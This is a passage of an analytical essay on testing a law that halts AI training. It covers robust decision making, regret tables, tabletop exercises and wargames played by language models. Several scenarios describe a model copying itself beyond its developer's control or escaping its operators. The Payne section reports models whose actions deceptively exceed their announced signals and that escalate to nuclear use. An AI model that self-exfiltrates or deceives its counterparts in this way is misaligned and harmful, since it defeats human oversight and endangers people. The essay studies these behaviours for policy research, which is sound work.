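Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes turned this idea into a procedure called robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The procedure looks for a robust plan, one that does acceptably across many futures rather than best in one. Applied to the halt, it might go as follows.

1. **List the levers.** These are the things the government controls, such as which warning sign triggers the halt, whether the halt is automatic, how long it lasts and how many inspectors to hire beforehand.
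2. **List the uncertainties.** These include r, the share of research that depends on experiments, how far behind rivals are, and whether the sign appears before a model becomes dangerous. Analysts give each one a range and need not agree on probabilities.
3. **Choose the measures.** Ministers might care about months gained for safety work, delays to new medicines, and whether any country trains a dangerous model before safeguards are ready. Analysts can report these separately, so that nobody has to agree at the start on how much each one matters.
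4. **Run every plan in every future.** A computer draws perhaps 2,000 combinations of the uncertain numbers and runs each plan through all of them. Because the plans face identical futures, differences in the results come from the plans and not from luck in the draw.
5. **Search for the conditions in which a plan fails.** Suppose an automatic halt fails in 400 of the 2,000 futures. A search program starts with all 2,000 and repeatedly trims away slices that contain few failures. It might end with 350 futures in which r is above 1.1 and a rival is less than six months behind. If 300 of those are failures, two simple conditions account for three-quarters of all the failures.
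6. **Revise the plan and repeat.** The government now knows that the halt is most likely to fail when progress feeds on itself and a rival is close. It could add an inspection agreement with that rival, or a shorter halt that gives less ground away, and test the new version in the same futures.

Ordinary planning tends to begin with agreement on what the future will look like, but for AI, reaching that agreement could take longer than decision-makers can wait. Robust decision making begins with the plans and tests each one across many possible futures to find where it fails. Two ministers who disagree about r can both accept that a particular halt fails when r is high and a rival is close, and can then argue about whether protecting against that case is worth the drawbacks.

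### A regret table

Regret is a common way to compare plans across futures. It is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The example here has three plans.

- Under **waiting**, the government does nothing until trouble appears.
- Under the **binding halt rule**, a law stops training automatically at the first sign of danger, even an ambiguous one.
- Under the **prepared halt**, the government hires inspectors, obtains legal powers and negotiates with rivals now, but stops training only when clear signposts appear. A signpost is an observable sign, named in advance, that triggers a change of plan.

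Progress may be slow, fast with clear signposts that arrive in time, or fast with clear signposts that arrive too late. The scores below are invented. The best possible score is 100, and regrets are in brackets.

| Plan | Slow progress | Fast, with warning | Fast, without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 90 (0) | 50 (25) | 10 (45) | 45 |
| Binding halt rule | 60 (30) | 70 (5) | 55 (0) | 30 |
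| Prepared halt | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 40 (15) | 15 |

Waiting is the best plan if progress is slow, so its regret there is zero. If progress is fast and comes without warning, waiting scores 10 while the binding rule scores 55, a regret of 45. The prepared halt does best on this test because its largest regret is only 15, even though it is the top plan in just one of the three futures.

A different plan ranks first under other definitions of robustness. A government that insisted on at least 55 points in every future, for example, would have to choose the binding rule. Analysts therefore need to explain which definition they used and why.

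Readers can also use the table to work out what they would have to believe to prefer another plan. If the two fast futures are equally likely, waiting has the highest average score only when the chance of slow progress is above about 73%. If the two futures other than "fast, without warning" are equally likely, the binding rule has the highest average only when the chance of that future is above about 45%. Ministers may find it easier to judge whether slow progress is more than 73% likely than to agree on its exact probability.

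Errors in the scores can also change the ranking. The prepared halt scores 40 when there is no warning, and its maximum regret would remain the lowest of any plan unless that score fell below 25. If the analysts think they could be wrong by 20 points, they shouldn't treat the ranking as settled.

### Adaptive plans and signposts

The prepared halt is an adaptive plan, which sets out what to do now, which signposts to watch, what level of each triggers a response, and what that response will be. This lets the government learn before it takes the most expensive step. In the table, the prepared halt scores 10 points less than waiting if progress is slow, because the government pays for inspectors it never needs. It scores 25 points more than waiting if progress is fast with warning, and 30 more if progress is fast without warning.

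The gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch index could serve as a signpost. The government might begin hiring inspectors when independent measurements reach 12% and order the halt at 15%. Cunningham and colleagues say that tracking their condition over time is arguably the most important empirical exercise for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. But AI companies hold most of the data, and they would have a reason to report 11% if 12% led the government to hire inspectors. The best current figure also relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

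A signpost must also appear early enough for the government to act. Suppose that the first doubling of S takes six months, the signpost appears after the eighth doubling, and danger begins after the tenth. In the simplest growth model, the government then has more than four years to act if r is 0.8, but only about four and a half months if r is 1.2. If inspectors take six months to hire and train, a plan that starts hiring at the signpost works only in the first case. Moving the signpost earlier gives the government more time but causes more false alarms, which is why the binding rule, with its low bar, scores only 60 if progress is slow.

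Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, makes a case for preparing to change course on a much larger scale, in military rivalry between great powers. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he argues that no country in an AI arms race can be confident of how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop or how a war with AI on both sides would end. He expects this uncertainty to last and to push governments towards alternatives to trying to win. He adds that if one power did become confident of winning, its adversary might see an existential threat and strike first.

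Drexler considers it unrealistic to ask governments to reverse their policies today. He proposes that they continue for now but prepare detailed plans for cooperation, to use when mounting risks break down the old consensus. By then, he thinks, AI will be able to design and deploy defences quickly and at scale, along with the systems each side needs to check what the other is doing. Changing course late would then be practical, provided that people had already worked out what to change to. The preparation is cheap and need not provoke opposition, since it consists of technical studies, analysis of how national interests might shift, and informal talks between experts from rival countries.

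The argument for preparing plans is strong even for someone who doubts the rest of Drexler's proposal, because a government that never uses them loses little. His timing is more doubtful. He wants the change to come late in the race but before a crisis, and he accepts that realistic scenarios might compress the transition into months. He relies on growing pressure to show leaders when to act and names no signposts. That pressure might also lead them to race harder, so an adaptive version of his proposal would need to specify which observable events should start the talks, and rivals would need to accept those events as triggers in advance.

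### Proposals for AI governance

Analysts have used robust decision making mainly for problems such as water supply and flood defence, but several people have proposed applying it to AI governance. One proposal is a shared, open model that would generate tens of thousands of futures, including events such as a blockade of Taiwan that cuts off the chip supply. Research institutes would adapt the model to test their own policies and choose signposts. Another proposal would simulate developers, regulators and users as separate agents with their own rules of behaviour, then search for regulations that work across many versions of that world.

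None of these proposals appears to have produced a finished analysis of a decision like the halt. *GATE* comes closest among the published models, because users can compare a cap on training with no cap under many assumptions. But it does not include rival governments, and users would still have to search the results for the conditions in which the cap fails.

### Where robustness can mislead

Robust decision making doesn't solve the problem of unawareness, because a plan that does well in 2,000 futures has been tested only on futures that the analysts' list of factors could produce. The regret table has the same weakness, and adding a fourth future can overturn its ranking. Analysts can widen the ranges and invite critics to add factors, but any factor that nobody thinks of will still be missing. They should also describe the result as "robust across the futures tested", because a minister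 who hears only "robust" may take it to mean safe.

Critics of minimising regret object that it can favour caution for its own sake, because the largest regret counts in full however unlikely it is. Suppose the chances are 94% for slow progress, 5% for fast progress with warning and 1% for fast progress without warning. Waiting then scores about 87 on average and the prepared halt about 79, yet the regret rule still rejects waiting because of what happens in the 1% case. A society that made every decision this way would give up a lot to protect itself against unlikely dangers.

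Adding a plan that nobody would choose can also make the decision rule more cautious. Suppose an adviser proposes an immediate ban on training large models, which scores 20 if progress is slow, 60 if it is fast with warning and 90 if it is fast without warning. The ban's own largest regret is 70. But it raises the best score in the last column from 55 to 90, which increases the largest regret to 50 for the prepared halt and 35 for the binding rule. The binding rule now wins, although the scores of both plans are unchanged.

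A defender of the regret rule can reply that people use it when they don't trust their probabilities. A 1% estimate for fast progress without warning might reflect a belief anywhere between 0.1% and 20%. That is a good reason to look at regrets, but not to ignore probabilities altogether. A government can rule out plans that do badly in any future it takes seriously, then ask what odds would justify each remaining plan. It should also leave out of the table any plan it would never adopt.

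### What AI assistance changes

AI speeds up most of this work. Language models can turn a written description into a program, add a missing factor and run the revised version the same day. They can also search for conditions in which a plan fails. Drexler expects AI to help explore very large numbers of options, and argues that no single system has to be impartial, because analysts can compare systems with different biases. The comparison helps less if the systems were trained on the same texts or start from the same model of the world.

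Building models faster doesn't supply the missing facts about r. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much progress depends on chips. They warn that testing whether a new method works at the largest scale takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for their own research. An AI assistant could build fifty models of the halt in a week, but each would need a guess for that figure until a company published it.

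## Role-playing exercises with human players

A numerical model can include a rival's response to the halt only if someone writes a rule for it. In a role-playing exercise, the person playing the rival learns that the halt has begun and must decide how to respond.

### How an exercise runs

An exercise on the halt might fill one afternoon. The organisers start by telling the players that a company's newest model has copied itself to computers abroad, and that the law requires training to stop by midnight. They divide the players into teams for the government, a rival state and two AI companies. Each team gets a sheet with its aims, its resources and some facts the other teams don't have. In each turn the teams bargain, then commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's. The referee decides what follows and describes the new situation. At the end the players drop their roles and explain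 what they were trying to do, which the other teams may have misread.

The referee's method matters because every later turn builds on the referee's rulings. Some referees rely on judgement, some use tables that weigh each side's resources, and many roll dice when the outcome of a move is uncertain. Language models can now also play or referee these games.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises that vary greatly in size. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players read a prompt and answer questions about what they would do. It often needs no referee, because no one has to work out the consequences of the answers. A full-scale wargame lasts days and can take more than a year to plan. Tabletop exercises, the usual format for advanced AI, fall in between.

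### What an exercise can find

Exercises are useful for finding options, misunderstandings and missing preparations. In a game about the halt, the rival team might offer to join if its own inspectors can enter American data centres, an option the government hadn't considered. The government team might believe that the halt covers small updates to existing models while the company teams believe it doesn't. When the deadline arrives, the players might discover that nobody knows which official can order a data centre to be switched off.

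Officials can check each of these discoveries afterwards without trusting the game. They can read the law to see who has the authority, or ask the companies how they interpret the word "training". For example, a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter, which simulated a smallpox attack on the United States, exposed conflicts between state and federal authorities and a lack of spare capacity in hospitals, according to *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020). People who doubted the scenario could still check hospital capacity by counting beds.

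There is no similar check for a probability. The share of games in which the rival team ignores the halt is not a forecast of how likely a real rival is to ignore it, and neither is the share of a program's runs with that outcome.

### Aircraft carriers on the game floor

The best-known case of gaming a new technology comes from the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where officers fought imaginary wars with model ships between the world wars. Over the same period, the US Navy changed from a fleet built around battleships to one built around aircraft carriers. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that the college's games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to this change.

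The navy's problem resembled the one governments have with advanced AI. It had no carrier until 1922, and no two carrier fleets fought each other until 1942. On the game floor, officers could work out how such a battle might go. A carrier's aircraft strike in bursts rather than steadily like guns, so the side that launched more planes first could wreck the other side's flight decks before they were of any use. This made the number of planes on each ship far more important than it had seemed, but officers could learn how many a carrier could operate only by trying it on a real ship. Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925. He pushed the crew of the navy's first carrier, the *Langley*, to operate more than 40 planes, up from about a dozen.

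Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, studied at the Naval War College in 1922 and 1923. He said in a speech there on 10 October 1960 that officers had re-enacted the war with Japan in the game rooms in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics toward the end of the war". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Saving Nimitz's Graybook* gives this wording and cites the college's archives. Some later versions differ. In one, quoted in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz diary unveils Naval War College legacy of learning*, the historian Craig Symonds says Nimitz claimed only that the games anticipated every event "at some level", which is much more plausible.

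An essay from the Hoover Institution calls the remark part of a "myth" that the college won the Pacific war just by doing its job well. The dispute is partly about degree, since the institution's webinar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026) credits the games with a foundational role in naval doctrine. But some evidence is hard to reconcile with Nimitz's claim. Pyke (2016) found that American assessments of Japan between the wars were accurate about its strategic position and industry but flawed about its tactics and technology. The attack on Pearl Harbor took the fleet by surprise, and in the night battles of 1942 Japanese torpedoes had a far longer range than American captains expected.

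Nimitz was also speaking 15 years after the war, to an audience at his old college. Officers who play enough games will eventually play through something like almost any later event, but they will also play through many events that never happen, and a student in 1935 had no way to tell which were which.

His more specific memories are better evidence of what he learned at the college. Students had to plan how to supply an advance across the Pacific, which he called an academic nightmare, and he said he learned the geography so well that he never needed a map to find the small atolls. By 1941 all but one of the navy's admirals had graduated from the college, so they also shared a method of planning. Neither benefit required the games to predict anything. The navy also had about twenty years to play, try ideas at sea and play again, while governments may have much less time with AI.

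### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. It grew out of a free-form game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team can take only two policy actions per turn, so it has to prioritize. It also decides how to use its research capacity, and it can keep either decision secret. Research follows a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on others. The top of the tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, the referee usually rolls dice to determine whether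 it is safe.

Most of the 43 games had 8 to 12 players, but five had between 20 and 60. Those five were held at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. The other groups that played included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

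Several patterns recurred:

- When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other, and governments usually acted only after a problem had appeared.
- Teams stole research from one another in nearly every game. In quite a few, the side that was about to lose the race attacked the leader.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the referee asked each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one was cheating.
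- No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the referee explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often prevented a catastrophe in the game. The contrast suggests that a government designing a halt should tie it to an early warning sign, while the companies still have something to gain by waiting. It also supports making the halt automatic, since players who reached the last step never chose to stop. Both ideas are worth studying, but the games can't establish either, because the referees' rules and dice decided whether a pause prevented a catastrophe.

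### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND, an American research organisation, has built several exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in most or all fields. In Tsunami, players act as national leaders who are bringing AGI into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural pressures. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents lessons about how states might behave and how to design such a game.

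RAND's larger series, Infinite Potential, simulates a crisis meeting. Players typically take the roles of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that each scenario is meant to be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to transformative AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of another scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. A later RAND report covers 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026, in five scenarios. Two concern energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. The other three are called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society.

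In Cyber Surprise, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system that can find and repair weaknesses in software. American spies start losing access to Chinese networks as the system repairs the weaknesses they relied on. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, and Taiwan's systems fail just before a typhoon. The attacker could be the Chinese state, an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, or someone else exploiting the confusion.

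RAND held six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentary on RAND's report, players were strikingly willing to escalate, even though they knew little about what the Chinese system could do, how far American models had progressed or who was behind the attacks. Many wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before they lost it, and some suggested stealing the model. Players repeatedly asked for playbooks written in advance for protecting infrastructure, limiting economic damage and working with allies.

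The seven two-hour Societal Warfare games ran from June 2025 to April 2026. The players were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. They also saw that state and local officials might have to act first, without clear communication from Washington.

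RAND recommends that the government learn more about what AI companies are building, write playbooks for incidents, and settle in advance which agency leads when an attack crosses state lines. It also recommends developing faster ways to identify attackers, including jointly with allies, and making agreements with AI developers and online platforms before a crisis. It wants the government to treat public trust in AI as a matter of national security, through measures such as retraining workers and credible safety commitments from the companies.

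All the players in the Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare games were on the American side, and China's actions came from the scenario. The games can show what American officials might lack in such a crisis, but they provide much less evidence about what China would do. One of the main takeaways from Societal Warfare, that hostile propaganda works because people already distrust the government and AI firms, may well be true, but the game is also weak evidence for it because no one played the public.

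### Writing out one future in detail

The AI Futures Project recommends a test it calls scenario scrutiny, which takes fewer resources. Someone who proposes a policy writes a detailed, plausible scenario in which the government adopts it, then looks for the point where the policy fails.

Suppose the law orders a halt to training when a model copies itself outside its developer's control. The story might begin on a Tuesday in March, when a security team finds a copy of the company's newest model on rented computers abroad. The transfer was started with an employee's password, so the company says the model may not have copied itself. The writer now has to say who decides whether the halt applies, and notices that the law names nobody. Suppose an inspector decides that it does, and training stops on Friday. The company uses its idle chips to run more copies of its existing models, which the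 law allows, and those models continue doing AI research. By June the company has deleted the stray copy and asks to restart training, but the law doesn't specify what would end the halt.

The writer has found three gaps in a page of text, and all three need fixing even if nothing like this happens in March. A summary such as "training stops until it is safe to resume" would have hidden them.

In a written scenario, one writer controls every actor, so the rival state can only do what the writer thinks of. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. In a role-playing exercise, a player who wants to win will look for moves that the law's drafter would prefer not to find. Analysts could therefore write a scenario first, fix the obvious gaps in the law, and then have players try to defeat the improved version.

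### What a repeated result shows

A result can recur in game after game without being a finding about the world. The strongest candidate for such a finding is that no team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. If the games were independent and each offered one chance to delay, one could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of delay was below about 7%, because a higher rate would produce 43 games without a delay less than 5% of the time.

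The 7% would describe only how often players like these delay in this game with these referees. The games were also not independent, because the same three people refereed all of them, compared notes as they went, and recruited many of the groups by word of mouth. If the 43 games contained only as much information as 10 independent ones, the upper limit would rise from 7% to 26%.

Some results also follow from the rules or the scenario. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Governments fell behind in most games because the players didn't act early enough to overcome this design, which isn't evidence that real governments would fall behind. Similarly, RAND's players found it hard to identify an attacker in a scenario designed to leave several suspects open.

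Players also bring shared assumptions. Teams playing China in Intelligence Rising tended to take safety seriously and behave more predictably than those playing the United States, and over the years the referees grew more accepting of the idea that China might win the race. But most of the players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones. Their behaviour may reflect how Western AI experts imagine the Chinese government more than it reflects the government itself.

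The records are also incomplete. The three referees, who helped design the game and wrote the paper, filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on client reports and memory for the rest. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses and would like other teams to build their own games so that people can compare the results.

A result deserves more weight if it recurs with different designers, rules and players. In both Intelligence Rising, which simulates a race lasting years, and Cyber Surprise, which simulates a crisis lasting about a week, players felt an urge to attack a rival who was about to pull ahead. Both exercises drew on Western specialists, so they may have missed the same things. Even so, a government planning a halt should take seriously the possibility that a rival will try to sabotage the leading company's models instead of joining the halt or ignoring it.

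### Prediction, discovery and rehearsal

Montgomery and Nelson, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, object to using fictional scenarios to predict what AI will do. Planners turn to scenarios because they can't estimate probabilities, but the scenarios still influence their sense of what is likely. People tend to anchor on one story and judge everything else against it. A frightening story can make them ignore how improbable it is.

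The detail that makes scenario scrutiny useful for finding gaps in a law also makes the story a poor forecast, because each added event makes the whole story less likely. If a story about the halt has five steps, and each is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 17%. Yet people often find a longer version more believable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

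As a historical warning, Montgomery and Nelson also cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who reported that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a very unlikely event, a surprise attack on the United States. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

The designers reply that their games are for discovery and practice. Girven, a researcher behind RAND's series, calls preparedness "a discipline" that people must practise before the future arrives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching tool. This is a good defence of a game that produces a list of missing powers and unanswered questions. It is weaker when the published lessons describe how states and companies will behave, as some from Intelligence Rising do. That game is also meant to raise awareness of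 catastrophic risks from AI, so players who leave more worried than they arrived may have learned something or may simply have been persuaded.

The critique's advice on realism can make scenarios less accurate. Montgomery and Nelson advise a "minimal rewrite of the future" that avoids major breaks in the path of technology. In 2019 and 2020, the designers of Intelligence Rising instead made AI advance faster than they expected, to challenge the players, and later found that this pace was closer to what happened.

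Montgomery and Nelson want governments to keep using scenarios but to vary them more and include ordinary ones. For the halt, that would mean playing some dull cases alongside the escaped model, such as a false alarm in which the stray copy turns out to be an engineer's backup. Officials who have practised only for a real escape might be slow to lift a halt that began by mistake, and the companies would then be less willing to report the next warning sign.

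## Simulations with language models as players and referees

The designers of Intelligence Rising needed almost four years to run 43 games with human players. With language models in every role, hundreds of games take hours, according to a September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. The models can play the actors, referee the games, or do both.

### How errors spread in an automated game

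An error can enter at any step of Forethought's design for automated scenario planning, but some errors spread much further than others.

| Step | Possible error in a simulation of the halt | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the scenario | The system assumes that inspectors can enter every data centre | Every run, unless the user varies this detail |
| Identify the actors | The system leaves out companies that rent chips to others | Every run |
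| Decide for each actor | The model playing the rival state gives in too easily | Later turns of that run, and other runs if the model always does this |
| Judge the effects | The referee overestimates how far smuggled chips can keep training going | Every later turn, in every run where the matter comes up |
| Repeat the game | The user orders too few runs | The chance of seeing rare events |
| Analyse the runs | The system misses a pattern | Only the report, because someone can analyse the same records again |

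The referee's errors are especially damaging because they build up from turn to turn. Suppose a real halt would have a 90% chance of surviving each of five turns, but the referee treats the chance as 80%. The chance of lasting all five turns is then 33% (0.8⁵) in the simulation, compared with 59% (0.9⁵) in reality, so an error of 10 percentage points per turn has grown to 26. Players also react to the rulings, so a simulated ally that sees the halt failing may abandon it, even if the model playing the ally imitates real governments perfectly. Forethought warns that systematic biases in the referee "would contaminate everything downstream".

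Forethought suggests that AI forecasting systems could inform the referee's judgement as they improve. It also proposes starting with games that already have written rules, which would leave the referee less to decide. But a simulation of 2030 might be only a coherent story. Until 2030, people can check it only indirectly, for example by running the system on past events. Researchers have tested several parts of the design separately, starting with the players.

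### The first experiments with AI players

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the best-known early experiments in 2024. Elbaum and Panter (2025) summarise its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each game, one language model played the leaders of eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model then updated the description of the world. All five models tested escalated, meaning they moved to more hostile actions, and none became more peaceful over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and was the only model its developer had not trained further on human ratings of its answers.

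Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts. Teams of national security specialists played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models then simulated the same teams. The models and the people agreed on much of the broad strategy, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. They were also poor at playing different kinds of people, since describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did.

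Benjamin Jensen and colleagues questioned seven models on 400 diplomatic and military situations. Elbaum and Panter report that the answers varied widely between models, and that the models were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom. All these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The results are most useful now as a warning that a game's outcome can depend on which model is used and which role it plays.

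### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The players were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Payne wanted games long enough for players to build reputations and exploit them, and the 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

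At the start of each turn, each player wrote an assessment of the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal declaring what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both players chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw the options as descriptions, and Payne gave each one a number for his analysis. A nuclear move had a 5–15% chance of being accidentally replaced by a more extreme one. The opponent saw only the more extreme move and couldn't tell that it was accidental.

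At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would strike the enemy's homeland. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, which an accident then escalated to all-out war.

After a player made a move at the nuclear level, including alerts and threats, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No player chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. The mildest action anyone took was to return to the starting position, which players did 45 times, or in about 7% of their choices.

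The separate signals allowed Payne to measure deception. When Claude took mild actions, they matched its signals 84% of the time. When it moved to the middle of the range, where actions began to involve nuclear weapons, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time at every level. GPT-5.2 was fairly reliable, but in games without a deadline it consistently held back, and its opponents took advantage.

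The results reversed when the game had a fixed end. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

In one 12-turn game, Claude had a large lead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won the game. The highest level GPT-5.2 reached on Payne's scale in a typical game was 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 (above a strategic nuclear threat) with one.

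These percentages come from very few games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline games also had different stories, such as a leader fighting for the survival of the regime, which could help explain the wins. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

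The reversal still matters for simulating the halt. A law might require companies to stop training by midnight or within a month. An analyst who tested only the month-long deadline might find that the simulated companies complied, but the same models might behave quite differently with hours to decide.

### Whether the models or the game caused the escalation

Payne suggests two reasons why no player ever conceded. Training might have made surrender harder for the models to learn than escalation, or they might have treated any concession as fatal to their reputation. The scoring rules may be a third reason. In every game, the referee was a formula that gave territory after each turn to whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, with more territory for a bigger gap. A player that conceded when its opponent did not would therefore lose territory automatically, and a large enough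 lead ended the game.

The War on the Rocks essay reports a different result from a different game. Its models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own aims and could describe any move instead of picking from a menu. In the first version, both sides avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and they again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third, Red had instructions to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

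The researchers propose that the aims built into a game cause escalation, rather than a disposition of the models. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: how freely players could choose their aims and how freely they could choose their moves. They say they don't know which difference changed the result.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the training texts instead. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to de-escalate or end a war after limited nuclear use. A model trained on these works may more readily produce reasons to escalate. Both this explanation and the one based on aims could be true. A model might avoid escalation by default but, when told to win, use the only kind of strategy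 its training texts cover in depth.

Small changes in how a user runs the model can also have large effects. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had done little to make it safe. They scored each country's actions on a scale from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear attack, and ran ten games for each change.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
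|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Reduce the randomness of the model's output | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced escalation by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to restrict the use of language models in national security, because ordinary users can take simple measures to control the models' tendency to escalate.

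That is a reasonable reply to people who worry about AI advisers, but it creates a difficulty for simulation. An official who wants cautious advice can ask the model to consider de-escalation, whereas an analyst who wants to know how a rival state would respond to the halt needs the model to be exactly as cautious as that state. The analyst could halve the simulated rival's aggression by adding a sentence to its instructions, but could not tell from the game which version was closer to the real government.

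### How well models imitate people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, is the usual starting point for this question. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered a long social survey as that person. Its answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The model was therefore about 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers (69 divided by 81), which is the figure people usually quote. Models given only basic facts such as a person's age, race and politics scored about 71% on this ratio.

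A larger set of tests was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of American survey participants from their answers to long questionnaires, then ran 19 new studies on both. Across 164 measures, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modeled averaged about 0.2. A correlation of that size means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

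The two studies measure different things. On many survey questions most people choose the same answer, so a model can often match a person's answer with little information about that person. A correlation measures only how well the model captures differences between people.

A simulation of the halt depends on those differences. If a model plays every foreign minister as roughly the average one, its games will miss the minister who walks out of the talks or makes an unexpected offer. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model able to mirror human decisions in a wargame wouldn't capture how weird people are.

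The survey evidence also comes from conditions much easier than a wargame's. Park's participants were ordinary Americans who had talked about their lives for two hours, and the researchers could check the model's answers against the real ones. A small group of officials would decide whether a rival state joins the halt, and no analyst will get a two-hour interview with them. They would also face a situation that no one has been in before.

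Panda and Reddie go further and call it a category error to treat games between language models as wargames. In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgement, and games between models only provide data about models. They would instead use AI to support human players by drafting scenarios, recording what happens and helping with rulings.

The War on the Rocks essay accepts that such games reveal much more about the models than about people, but argues that the models are worth studying because teams of people and AI systems may soon make strategic decisions together. If a rival government is likely to ask an AI system how to respond to the halt, an analyst can ask the same system and see what it recommends. The analyst needs only the right system and a good guess at what the government would tell it, but would still not know whether the officials would take the advice.

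### Language models as referees

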